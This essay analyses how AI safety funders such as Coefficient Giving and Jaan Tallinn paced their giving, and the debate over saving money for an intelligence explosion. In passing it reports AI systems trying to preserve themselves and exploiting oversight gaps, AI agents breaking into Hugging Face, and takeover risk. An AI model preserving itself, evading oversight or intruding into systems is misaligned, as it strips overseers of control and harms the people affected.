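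Safety researchers can test a prediction about dangerous behaviour only on an AI system capable of that behaviour, so more capable AI helps their work. By 2024, they had suggestive evidence of AI systems trying to preserve themselves and exploiting gaps in human oversight. Ord had given a similar reason in 2014 for leaving most research on particular risks until the threats were clearer. But a funder who waits for that reason has to notice when to start spending and have people ready to spend the money. By Berger's account, Open Philanthropy was late in doing both.

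Concern about short timelines temporarily made the staffing problem worse. Ajeya Cotra, who managed the technical grants, decided in 2024 to focus on tracking AI capabilities and planning for transformative AI within a few years. Open Philanthropy looked outside for a senior replacement with technical experience but didn't find one. Peter Favaloro, who was already on its staff, took over late in the year. Open Philanthropy had recognised early on that AI information security, such as preventing theft of a company's models, was important, but nobody had clear responsibility for it.

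In early 2025, Favaloro's team published a call for proposals that listed the research directions it found most promising and offered at least $40 million over the following months. It also changed its approval process for these grants to decide faster. Coefficient Giving says it made $46 million in technical AI safety grants in 2024, slightly below the earlier estimate, and $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. These grants rose from about 7% to about 15% of its total giving. The figures exclude grants for AI policy and for recruiting and training people, which other teams handle.

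Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Redwood Research received an especially large grant of $36 million in November 2025. If the year's technical total includes that grant, the grant accounts for almost a quarter of it. Redwood was one of two organisations that OpenAI later asked to analyse how its AI agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Open Philanthropy had helped Redwood get started years earlier, and few groups could have used a grant of that size without such early support.

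New donors probably explain little of the increase in technical grants. Coefficient Giving told Transformer that other donors had recently contributed over $300 million to its work on global health and wellbeing. That is about as much as all the outside money it directed in 2024 and 2025. It had also helped move tens of millions of dollars in a single year from other donors to projects on catastrophic risks, but Good Ventures remained by far the most important source.

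The effect of shorter timelines is harder to separate from the other causes. Berger's stated reason for expanding was that capable AI had made safety research more productive, so a shortage of money and talent now limited progress more than a shortage of useful ideas did. This would justify spending more even if AGI were decades away, but the same advances led many people to expect AGI sooner. Karnofsky had argued in 2021 that transformative AI might come within 15 years, and technical grants were still only $46 million three years later. Whatever effect timelines had, Open Philanthropy spent quickly only once someone was in charge of the grants and researchers had projects it wanted to fund.

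### What the early grants bought

Berger thinks that the grants of the previous decade look better every year. His main example from AI is MATS, a programme that trains people for careers in AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019 to the student project that MATS grew out of. The first MATS group had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By early 2026, MATS was running several groups a year, each with around 100 people, and reported that more than 80% of its alumni worked full-time in AI safety and security.

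MacAskill would count such a grant as investing. If the alumni owe their careers to the programme, no index fund could have done as well over those years. But some of them would have entered the field anyway, since MATS admits only 4–7% of applicants and so selects people who already have good prospects. Berger also chose the example knowing how it had turned out. He mentions that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025. A fair estimate of the return on field-building would have to include the small grants from 2019 that failed.

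The example suggests that Open Philanthropy did more than wait during its years of low spending. Berger says that a lack of talent and uncertainty about strategy held it back at first, so it mostly funded training programmes and new research centres and gave them freedom to explore. It kept most of its money in reserve while funding people who could later use it.

### Whether to spend faster

In the report on 2024, Berger called it a "central (and open) question" whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster, now that timelines to transformative AI seemed to have shortened. Cook and Corlouer had tried to answer the same question with their model. Berger wrote that a major consideration was whether Open Philanthropy could find opportunities that would absorb the money quickly and still use it well.

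In the 2026 letter, a year later, he was more worried that time was short. He wrote that people with short AGI timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had. He had at first doubted that AI work was as important as his colleagues thought, and each year he had half expected progress to slow down. Fast progress now seemed to him like the default, although he noted that financial bubbles also form when people extrapolate from recent gains. His colleague Claire Zabel was building a team to prepare projects in case AGI arrived soon, and other teams were looking for ways to act more urgently.

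Tuna's view changed in a similar way. She told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy she had cared most about global health and had not fully felt the urgency of AI safety. She attributed the change to the accumulating evidence of AI progress and her trust in the colleagues closest to it, and said it "wasn't a single argument". She also said that she and Moskovitz try to "move faster to spend down our resources", but her example was lead poisoning, where they had waited for more research while children suffered permanent harm. The remark therefore does not show that AI timelines set the foundation's overall pace.

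The letter also warned that AI grants might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff had too little time. They could give more to existing groups, which is quick, or help to found new ones, which takes much more work per dollar at first but lets the field use more money later. Many of the best grants had gone to new groups for which staff first had to recruit a founder. If giving more soon conflicted with longer-term growth, Berger preferred the growth, and some teams would concentrate on starting organisations that could expand substantially in 2027 and 2028.

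This choice depends on timelines too. A group founded in 2026 that reaches full size in 2028 is of little use if AGI arrives in 2027, so a funder confident of such an early date would fund existing groups instead. Berger's preference makes sense for someone who takes short timelines seriously but still expects several more years before AGI. He described the approach to AI as diversified, with grants that seem useful in many possible futures.

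Hiring more grantmakers should ease the shortage, and Coefficient Giving planned to add about 70 people in 2026. It has to compete for some of them with AI companies that pay millions of dollars a year. Berger was considering higher salaries and expected to help grantees pay more too. The AI boom therefore raises the cost of the work that donors enriched by it want to fund. Cotra, Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith, who had led much of the thinking about AI strategy, all left in 2025. Berger welcomed the growth of other places where such people could work, but said that Coefficient Giving still needed researchers who could turn a theoretical paper into a grantmaking plan.

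By September 2026, Smith was reporting that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion that year. Berger said it had already spent more than twice as much as "last year", presumably meaning by the same point in 2025. If Good Ventures still supplied four-fifths of the total, it would be giving $1.6 billion a year. That would be 16% of a $10 billion fortune, which would last less than eight years if it earned 5% annually. Cook and Corlouer recommended spending 12% a year for a median AGI date of 2040 and medium difficulty.

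That calculation probably overstates the rate. New donors may have supplied more of the $2 billion than they did in 2025, and Moskovitz's wealth may have grown. The total covers malaria, farm animals and housing as well as AI. In March, Berger had said he expected growth because Good Ventures was eager to give faster, the AI boom was likely to create new donors, and governments had cut their aid budgets. He also said that new technology and Open Philanthropy's years of hiring and exploring had produced more projects worth funding, and that progress in AI raised the stakes. Timelines had become one of his stated reasons for speed, but in the letter he did not present the growth as the answer to his question from the year before.

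### Jaan Tallinn's pledge

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to create Skype, is another large funder of AI safety. Tallinn, in *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*, made a public commitment about how much he would give from 2020 to 2024. For the last of those years, Tallinn (2025), in *Jaan Tallinn’s 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, calculates the minimum as 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency:

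20,000 × $2,100 = $42 million

He gave $51 million in grants, plus $2 million for administration and for software that helps donors choose grants. His minimum commitment is tied to the price of ether, so he owes more when ether is expensive. Because the formula uses the lowest price of the year, he could always meet the commitment by selling no more than 20,000 coins. The formula does not take AI into account. A donor who wanted to respond to timelines could instead have promised a share of his wealth that rose as AGI came closer.

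When asked whether he had a plan for giving away the rest in light of his timelines, Tallinn replied that he had "no plan". He said his timelines were very uncertain, and even if he knew that money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on". That is a problem for models in which funders should spend quickly before AGI, because they assume that more money always buys some additional safety, though with diminishing returns. Tallinn has years of experience in the field and doubts that he could find good uses for a large sum on short notice.

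Much of Tallinn's giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has an unusual way of choosing grants. For each applicant, every evaluator estimates how much good another dollar would do at different grant sizes. Tallinn makes similar estimates of the value of following each evaluator's judgement. Software then simulates how the evaluators would distribute different amounts of money, and Tallinn can adjust the result. Because the process accounts for diminishing returns on every grant, a round with many strong applicants can justify a larger total than a round with few.

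The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that twelve evaluators recommended $34.33 million in 2025, more than the $10–20 million the fund had expected. The largest listed recommendation, about $2 million, was for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Applicants had already received about $6 million in "speculation grants" before the round ended. Another $9.7 million or so was in matching pledges, which pay out only if other donors also give. The fund introduced these pledges to bring in more donors and make its grantees less dependent on one person.

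An incomplete list of Tallinn's grants shows his giving rising from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. He said his giving was limited partly by cryptocurrency prices and partly by the difficulty of selling some of his assets. By the end of March 2025, he had made over $4 million in new grants. The 2025 round suggests that he did not slow down much after his five-year pledge ended, although a total for one fund is not comparable with a total for all his giving.

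### Investing in AI to pay for AI safety

Some of the assets Tallinn cannot easily sell are shares in AI companies. He and Moskovitz both invested in the first large funding round of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and FTX later bought $500 million of its non-voting shares. When a critic objected, Tallinn described his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He thought Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, followed similar policies.

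Tallinn gave three reasons. Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other investors without him. The amount he gives depends on how rich he is. And his giving is needed more if AI progresses quickly, which is also when AI shares should do best.

Because of the last reason, the shares are a hedge against short timelines. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and a given amount of spending on safety does three times as much good if progress is fast. A donor can hold ordinary shares that will be worth $150 million in either case, or AI shares that will be worth $250 million if progress is fast and $50 million if it is slow. Both average $150 million. With η at 1, holding the AI shares is as good as having about 11% more money in ordinary shares, because the AI shares are worth most when the money is most useful.

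The hedge works only if the donor can turn the shares into grants in time. In the same example, the donor has to be able to sell about 87% of the AI shares if progress is fast, or ordinary shares would have been better. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Tallinn acknowledged that in very short timelines his policy "does not work too well", because most of the money could still be tied up in start-ups when it was needed.

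Critics also argue that the investment does affect the company. One argued that early investors matter much more than later ones, and that many of Anthropic's first employees joined because people concerned about AI safety seemed to endorse it. If so, the investment may have helped a new competitor enter the race and brought AGI closer, adding to the danger it was meant to hedge against. The same critic thought that investors who criticise a company in public will struggle to get into its later funding rounds, and so have a reason to keep quiet. Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, declined to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid signalling approval and partly to avoid being biased by a financial interest.

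Tallinn agreed that the signal of approval was a real concern and said it had made him hesitate. He said that having investors known to care about safety might have helped Anthropic recruit at first, though he was not sure. But he did not think the world would clearly be better if he had declined. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened.

These objections, and the difficulty of selling, are most serious for an early stake in a private company, where an investor's name can influence recruits and the shares may be impossible to sell for years. A donor who buys shares in a large listed company gives it little money or prestige and can sell within a day. But such shares may rise less if AI progresses quickly, so a safer version of the policy is probably also a weaker hedge.

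### Money from Anthropic and OpenAI

By 2026, the success of AI companies had created potential donors much richer than Moskovitz or Tallinn. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer values the pledges at about $5.4 billion each, or $37.8 billion together, based on Anthropic's $380 billion valuation in February 2026 and Forbes's estimate that each co-founder owns about 1.8% of the company. Two of the co-founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, have also signed Giving What We Can's pledge to donate at least 10% of their income, as have other Anthropic employees.

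Little of this wealth was available to spend at first. In late February 2026, Anthropic began letting current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. Buyers reportedly struggled to find sellers because many employees thought the company would become more valuable. An employee who keeps shares to give more later is, in effect, following Tallinn's policy and takes the same risk that the money will come too late. Anthropic and OpenAI also planned to sell shares to the public, which would make it much easier for owners to turn their holdings into cash. In early September, Smith still described these sales as expected later in the year.

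The pledges may also take a long time to become grants. David Callahan, the editor of *Inside Philanthropy*, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy and have not decided what to support. He expected Anthropic's co-founders to keep their promises eventually. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism, was more doubtful and pointed to value drift. Giving What We Can's pledge is not legally binding. A ten-year delay may be acceptable to a donor to global health, but it should worry anyone who expects AGI within that time, even if every pledge is sincere.

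Some groups that could use the money will not take it. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, and from people it works with directly on major decisions about managing risk. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, does accept money from large AI companies. Critics also expect donors who own Anthropic shares to avoid groups that want to stop or slow AI development. The new money may therefore reach some kinds of AI safety work long before others, and groups that check Anthropic's claims may need to keep relying on donors like Moskovitz.

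The sums could be far larger than any in the field's history. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the planned share sales would generate about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners spent 10% of this a year, they would give about $37 billion, more than 18 times what Coefficient Giving expected to give in 2026. At 5%, the minimum for many American foundations, they would give about $18.5 billion. Berger noted that even $37 billion would be less than 10% of all philanthropy in the United States.

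Smith says Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation will probably handle much of this money. Both fund medical research as well as what the OpenAI Foundation calls AI resilience, so AI risk will receive only part of what either gives. The OpenAI Foundation hired one of Berger's colleagues, Jacob Trefethen, to lead its work on using AI against disease. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much would come to Coefficient Giving, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will each decide for themselves. The 10% rate is an assumption in Ransohoff's model, and no prospective donor has promised to spend at that pace.

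### The decisions and the reasons given

The table lists the main decisions about the pace of giving from 2019 to 2026.

| Year | Funder | Decision | Stated reason | Timelines or influentialness named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | Open Philanthropy | Held total grants at just over $200 million a year | Building teams and examining its most debatable beliefs | Timelines, but for dividing money between causes |
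| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | Gave $100 million to GiveWell's charities | Many spending levels looked equally good, and the donors preferred to give sooner | No |
| 2020 | Founders Pledge | Recommended a long-term investment fund | Investment growth and better opportunities later | Influentialness, since MacAskill's post helped to prompt the project |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Doubled total grants, mostly through GiveWell's charities | Higher assets and more money expected from other donors | No |
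| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Cut its plan for GiveWell's charities from $500 million to $350 million | Assets had fallen by about 40% | No |
| 2022–2023 | Open Philanthropy | Paused new commitments on catastrophic risks | Lower assets and the loss of FTX's money | No |
| 2024 | Good Ventures | Left some sub-causes and stopped entering new ones by default | The donors' limited energy and conviction | No |
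| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Committed about $50 million to technical AI safety | Difficulty hiring and disappointing earlier results | No |
| 2024 | Tallinn | Gave $51 million, against a minimum of $42 million | A pledge linked to the price of ether | No; he called his timelines too uncertain for a plan |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | Raised technical AI safety grants to $157 million | More capable AI had made research more productive | Indirectly, through AI progress |
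| 2025 | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Backed $34.33 million of grants, against an expected $10–20 million | Evaluators' estimates of what each grant would achieve | No |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Planned rapid growth, and was on track to give $2 billion | More good projects, new donors and Good Ventures' wish to give faster | Timelines, as one reason among several |

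## Giving now or saving for the intelligence explosion

In 2020, MacAskill advised altruists to invest because he thought the present was probably not the hinge of history. By 2025 he believed that humanity was entering one of the most critical periods ever, but in July 2026 he was again advising large donors to invest, for a different reason. He now expects an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research, and he thinks donors will do more good by spending most of their money during it than before it.

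### MacAskill's change of mind

In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in February 2025, MacAskill said he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, with an intelligence explosion soon after. Rob Wiblin reminded him of his old scepticism and asked what he thought of it now.

MacAskill answered by contrasting two ways of forecasting. The "outside view" starts from how things usually go. On this view, any given moment is unlikely to be the crucial one, and technology will probably keep advancing at the steady pace of the past century. The "inside view" starts from whatever is driving events. In early 2020, someone who understood that coronavirus cases were growing exponentially could see that the world was about to change, even though this couldn't be predicted from broad trends. MacAskill had informally compared the two views since 2017, and he thought the inside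 view had led to better predictions about Covid and its vaccines, solar power and AI. Some people who relied on it had also invested on the basis of their forecasts and earned far more than the market.

This was a loose test, and MacAskill wished he had done it more formally. The successes came from a few people in his own circle, and he may have noticed them partly because they turned out to be right. He also said that superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, did not share many of his new views.

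His evidence about AI was more specific. AI systems were doing fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, the skill an intelligence explosion would require. Researchers had also documented fast growth in the computing power behind AI and in the efficiency of its algorithms. In 2020 he had complained that the case for a hinge mostly did not extend any measured trend. By 2025 the case did extend measured trends, although an intelligence explosion was still an inference from them.

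He also gave a reason to single out the next five to ten years. AI is progressing quickly partly because companies are spending much more on it, and that spending cannot outgrow the rest of the economy for long. If it started at 1% of the economy and its share tripled every year, it would reach 100% in just over four years. Such an increase can happen only once, so AGI is unusually likely to arrive while it lasts. Unlike most of the earlier arguments about the hinge, this one applies to a particular decade. It also implies that if spending levels off before anyone builds AGI, progress will slow and the wait may be long.

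Forecasts in 2026 still differed by decades. At the fast end, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 477* in October that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", though as a co-founder of Anthropic he has a stake in the subject. Dickens used a median of seven years in his calculation for donors. In a January note, Forethought, the research group where MacAskill now works, considered three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the 2035 case, current methods may hit their limits and cause a brief "AI winter" first. A donor who takes all three dates seriously has to plan for a wait of one to nineteen years.

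### Giving before the new donors arrive

In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman, who works on an early warning system for engineered pandemics, argued that money would soon be much less scarce. Many of Anthropic's employees shared the outlook of effective altruists, and a public sale of shares would let them give on a large scale. He imagined having $200,000 for a charity that would receive $1 million from others in the first year and $10 million in the second. He could give it all in the first year or half in each. The second $100,000 would increase the charity's funding by 9% if he gave it in the first year, but by only 1% if he waited until the second.

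With logarithmic returns, the early gift does almost nine times as much good. To do as much good by waiting, Kaufman would have to turn the $100,000 into about $909,000 within a year. The advantage is smaller if returns diminish more slowly. With the η of 0.375 that Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell's charities, the early gift does a little over twice as much good.

A tenfold rise in funding within a year is a strong assumption. One commenter put funding related to effective altruism at about $900 million a year, so a tenfold rise would take about $9 billion. That is 3% of Anthropic's expected valuation at the time, $300 billion. Kaufman acknowledged that the company could fail, that the sale could take a long time, or that employees might prefer other causes.

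Another objection is that large funders could also see the new money coming, so they should already have moved their spending forward until an extra dollar did about as much good in one year as in the next. This would be convincing if funders could spend as quickly as they wanted, but Open Philanthropy lacked the staff to make enough technical AI safety grants in 2024, so some good early opportunities probably remained.

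Kaufman thought the best early gifts would help charities prepare to use the later money, because programmes take time to grow. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (May 2026), he reported that he and his wife had drawn on their savings to give away 81% of their 2025 income, after giving half since 2014. He mentioned the new donors, but gave more weight to his belief that the years before very powerful AI were a critical window.

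He imagined three futures for the savings. If AI goes very badly, they will be useless. If it goes very well, the world will be so rich that his family will not need them. The savings would improve his family's life only if AI turns out to matter little, which he thought increasingly unlikely. For 2028 he gave a 10% chance that things will have gone very badly, a 10% chance that they will have gone very well, and a 35% chance that the world will be strange without being clearly good or bad. That leaves 45% for a fairly ordinary 2028. If he is wrong about AI, the family could live on its remaining savings and rental income.

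Kaufman's three futures are a good reason not to save for retirement, but a weaker reason not to save for later giving. He considers what the money could do for his family once the outcome is known, but a charitable fund could also pay for work while the outcome is still undecided, including in the strange futures to which he assigns a 35% probability.

### How much a given date is worth

People who concentrate on early AGI often say that fewer people are preparing for it and that the danger is greater. Forethought's January note accepts both points but adds another question, which is how good the future will be if the work succeeds. The value of work against an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is

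reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

For work that tries to improve a future without a takeover, the value is

improvement in that future × chance of avoiding a takeover

MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor each estimated the value of a future without a takeover, which they treated as the chance of getting close to the best possible future. They multiplied four probabilities, each assuming success in the rows above it. The columns give the date by which AI fully automates AI research.

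| Chance of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly everything by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other global catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
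| Reflecting well and reconciling different values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 4.2% |

Taylor and MacAskill both give 2035 the highest value, roughly 30–50% above 2027. The note puts it 55–90% above 2045, but Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 16%, not the 14% she gives, so the gap is closer to 60–75%. If AI arrives early, its abilities may grow so fast that a small group can seize power before institutions react. If it arrives late, Taylor and MacAskill think China is more likely to lead, and they see a much higher risk of extreme concentration of power in that case.

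Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the rows on values and reflection, where Taylor calls her figures "illegible guesses". Taylor and MacAskill warn that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. Their formula is more useful than their numbers. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. If 2035 is three times as likely as 2027, the threshold rises to about 4 to 4.5 points.

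Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well meet the first threshold, because people will be scarcer than money if AI arrives soon. They advise funders to focus on dates closer to 2035, since it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully within a year or two. Effective altruism's resources have grown by 10–25% a year, and at that rate they would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. For work on improving a future without a takeover, they tentatively favour 2045, by which time they expect a takeover to be less likely.

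A funder preparing for 2035 still has to start some work early, because recruiting students, supporting junior politicians and building a field of AI safety in China all take years to produce results. Donors who save by holding AI shares also face a problem. According to the note, today's leading AI companies are likely to be the best investments if AGI comes soon, when funders will have the least time to spend the proceeds. By 2035 an AI winter may have cut the value of those shares, or other companies may have overtaken today's leaders.

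### The case for saving

MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue more directly for waiting in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a July 2026 podcast episode about research still at an early stage. They say a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, because market prices do not seem to reflect what AI will do. Tenfold growth over five years is a return of about 58% a year. With tenfold growth and an even chance that the money becomes useless before anyone spends it, waiting is still better if a later dollar does more than a fifth as much good as a dollar today.

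MacAskill and Davidson also deny that AGI is a hard deadline for spending. In Cook and Corlouer's model, money had no value once AGI arrived, which favoured spending early. MacAskill and Davidson think that much of the best spending will become possible only during the intelligence explosion, when donors can hire AI instead of people. Organisations now grow slowly because they struggle to find and train staff. Once an AI system can do a job, a funder can run as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for. That would remove the shortage of skilled people that had held back Open Philanthropy's technical grants.

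A donor could direct this labour towards neglected research, which MacAskill and Davidson call "differential intellectual development". Their examples include defences against biological weapons, information security, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. They also mention subjects that require little beyond thinking, such as population ethics and how groups should combine their members' preferences. They expect "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than large institutions, but worry that only a small elite will have superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice.

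The expected returns are the easiest part of this case to question. One reader on Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, objected that if Nvidia were obviously going to keep making people rich, more people would buy it. The reply was that shares in Anthropic, Nvidia and similar companies had already done extremely well. This suggests that investors used to underestimate AI, but not that they still do. Tenfold growth would raise Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion to $3.8 trillion, and hundredfold growth would raise it to $38 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. An intelligence explosion might make the economy large enough for that, but a donor who counts on hundredfold growth is assuming an extreme version of the forecast.

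MacAskill and Davidson raise several doubts of their own. New donors may already be paying for the best work by then. Spending too much could attract grifters or distort the field, and a richer world may offer worse opportunities. Donors' values may also drift, and someone who becomes a hundred times richer may no longer want to give the money away. They suggest that donors bind themselves in advance by irrevocably handing control to independent foundations with fixed constitutions. In Forethought's October 2026 episode, *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*, MacAskill and Taylor again discuss why wealthy donors should consider handing much of their giving to others.

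Such a transfer protects the money from the donor's change of heart, but the donor can no longer respond to news. If AGI starts to look much closer than expected, the trustees need permission to spend early, under conditions set out in the constitution. Founders Pledge had counted the freedom to change one's mind as one of the main benefits of saving.

### A shrinking share

In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, published by Manifund in August, Carol N (2026) responds to a draft in which MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thought the right figure was more like 30–50%. Spread over the remaining three years and five months, MacAskill's estimate comes to about 1.5% of the original budget each year, and Carol N's to about 9–15%.

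The amounts are large for donors on the scale of Moskovitz and Anthropic's co-founders, whose fortune and pledges total about $48 billion by the previous section's estimates. MacAskill's 5% would be about $700 million a year, which fits his view that present opportunities are worth "hundreds of millions per year". Carol N's range would be roughly $4–7 billion a year, at least twice what Coefficient Giving expected to give to all its causes in 2026.

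Carol N's main objection to waiting is that other people's giving will grow faster than a donor's investments. The people most likely to fund work on AI own AI shares, and many cannot sell them yet. Suppose a donor can supply half of all the funding this year by giving $1 billion. If the donor waits, that money grows to $10 billion. But the money that others are waiting to give, $100 billion a year at today's prices, also grows tenfold, so the donor would supply only about 1% of the total. If a gift does good in proportion to its share of the funding, waiting makes it 50 times less effective.

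Logarithmic returns give the same factor of 50 for the last dollar of the gift, and about 69 for the whole billion. For any value of η, the good that the last dollar does by waiting, compared with giving it now, is

10 × (1,000 ÷ 2)^−η × improvement in opportunities

The first number is the growth of the fund. The second term accounts for the rise in total funding from $2 billion to $1,000 billion. With η at 1, the product is one-fiftieth before any improvement in opportunities, so they would have to become 50 times better for the donor to break even.

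The return on AI shares doesn't affect this result. If everyone's shares rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold, each donor's part of the total stays the same. The factor of 50 comes entirely from the $100 billion a year that others can't yet give, which is 50 times the $2 billion available now. Cheaper AI labour makes no difference either. If a dollar buys every donor ten times as much research, 1% of the money still buys 1% of the research. With logarithmic returns, waiting is better only if a 1% increase in the total work does at least 50 times as much good during the intelligence explosion as it does today.

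The result is much less severe if returns diminish more slowly. With η at 0.7, the value Cook and Corlouer used for safety research, a dollar given now does about eight times as much good as a saved dollar. If AI also makes research ten times cheaper, that falls to about four times as much. With η at 0.375, giving now and waiting do almost equal good even before opportunities improve. AI labour might also lower η for work on AI risk, because funders would no longer run out of qualified people to hire.

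The figure of $100 billion a year is also doubtful. American philanthropy alone exceeds $370 billion a year, so a donor with $1 billion can provide half the funding only for a narrow set of causes. The factor of 50 therefore requires all of the $100 billion to go to those causes too. Ransohoff's estimate of the new philanthropic assets implied about $37 billion a year for all causes combined, if their owners gave away 10%. If a fifth of that went to AI risk, the factor would be about 4. Opportunities might well improve fourfold, but a fiftyfold improvement is much harder to believe.

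Carol N's argument changes the advice that follows from Trammell's model of two foundations, in which the patient foundation waits because an impatient one is already funding the early years. In 2026, many of the richest donors are giving late because their shares are hard to sell, however patient they are. A donor who already has cash can therefore fund early work that the others cannot fund yet. If MacAskill persuades the other donors to wait as well, even more of the money will arrive at once.

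It also weakens Tallinn's reason for holding AI shares, which was that they would be worth most when safety work needed money most. If the shares rise sharply, every other donor who owns them becomes richer too. The shares remain a good hedge only if donors' combined funds are still too small for the work.

### Whether people will still be in control

Waiting also fails if people lose control of AI before the money does any good. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called MacAskill's position "bonkers". In his view, people will by then be dead, have lost, or be winning. If they are winning, funding will be abundant and the best opportunities will already be gone. MacAskill and Davidson are counting on an intermediate period when AI can do most of the work but people can still direct it.

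Carol N thought the two men also differed about what the money is for. MacAskill believes that even if humanity survives, its future could turn out far better or far worse, so aiming for the best future matters more than preventing extinction. Suppose, as in his January estimates, that there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover and that a future without one has a 5% chance of being close to the best possible. Eliminating the takeover risk would raise the overall chance of such a future by 0.5 percentage points, while raising the 5% to 6% would add 0.9 points. If the 5% were instead 25%, which is nearer to Taylor's figures, eliminating the risk would add 2.5 points and would clearly be the better choice.

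A donor who agrees with MacAskill still has to spend before others make the decisions that matter. Some of those decisions could become permanent (value lock-in) because, as he said in the 2025 interview, an AGI could store backup copies of its goals and correct any errors in them. He worried, for example, that if the law begins by treating AI systems as mere software, people who don't care about those systems' interests will start with the advantage. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) discuss which problems people can leave to a later superintelligence that shares their aims, and warn that some challenges will arise and some opportunities will close before it can help.

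In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he expected people to hand more of their decisions to AI as they came to trust it. A few companies are now deciding how those systems will behave. If he is right, some of the most valuable spending would go toward influencing those companies before people have handed over many of their decisions.

Carol N objected most strongly to MacAskill's suggestion that donors could eventually "offload" the running of a foundation to an aligned AI, one that shares their aims. Carol N said that waiting until AI is even more capable and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounded like letting AI take over. A donor can use AI for research without giving it control of the foundation. But the objection is strong for alignment research, because the donor needs trustworthy AI to find out how to make AI trustworthy. It is weaker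 for vaccines or information security, where people may be able to check whether the product works.

The time available for hiring AI could also be short. In Forethought's 2027 case, funders probably cannot spend most of their money before AI automates its own research, and they have little time afterwards to use human-level AI before something far more capable arrives. Cook and Corlouer guessed that funders with six months' warning could use only 10% of their capital. In that case, a funder whose money had grown tenfold could spend only the original sum in time, and would gain nothing from the growth.

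Money can buy AI labour only if companies will sell it. The companies say they will redirect resources to safety during what Ajeya Cotra and Wiblin call "crunch time", the period when AI is rapidly improving itself. According to Wiblin's summary of their interview, recorded in October 2025, no company has said what fraction of its AI labour it will redirect, and competition may make the pressure to continue irresistible. If companies redirect too little, donors could fill the gap. But a company in a close race might also keep its best systems and computing power for itself, and a donor's savings would then buy much less than MacAskill and Davidson hope.

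### Work that cannot wait

MacAskill wants donors to keep giving. He distinguishes three uses of their money: funding the projects they would have funded anyway, investing to give more later, and spending now in ways that will let them give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. He thinks the third will often look best. Carol N mostly agrees, but sees little difference between the third and ordinary giving, because most grants help organisations get started and teach donors what works. New groups need time to decide what to do and to earn trust, and few donors have moved quickly from small sums to huge ones. If Carol N is right, part of the dispute over 5% and 30–50% may be about how each side classifies the same grants.

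MacAskill's greatest doubt about his own argument supports the same conclusion. He worries that learning to give on a huge scale may require real-world lessons that each depend on the one before, and that no amount of AI labour can speed them up. In 2025 he had described a similar limit on science. AI might speed up mathematics enormously, but an ideal trial of how childhood diet affects lifespan would still take about 70 years, and new drugs would still need human trials and official approval.

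This suggests saving money for research that AI can do by thinking and paying now for work that takes a fixed amount of time. In a comment on Carol N's post, Denkenberger cited growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories as examples of such work. He wanted these preparations finished well before AGI because he expected the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to rise as it approached.

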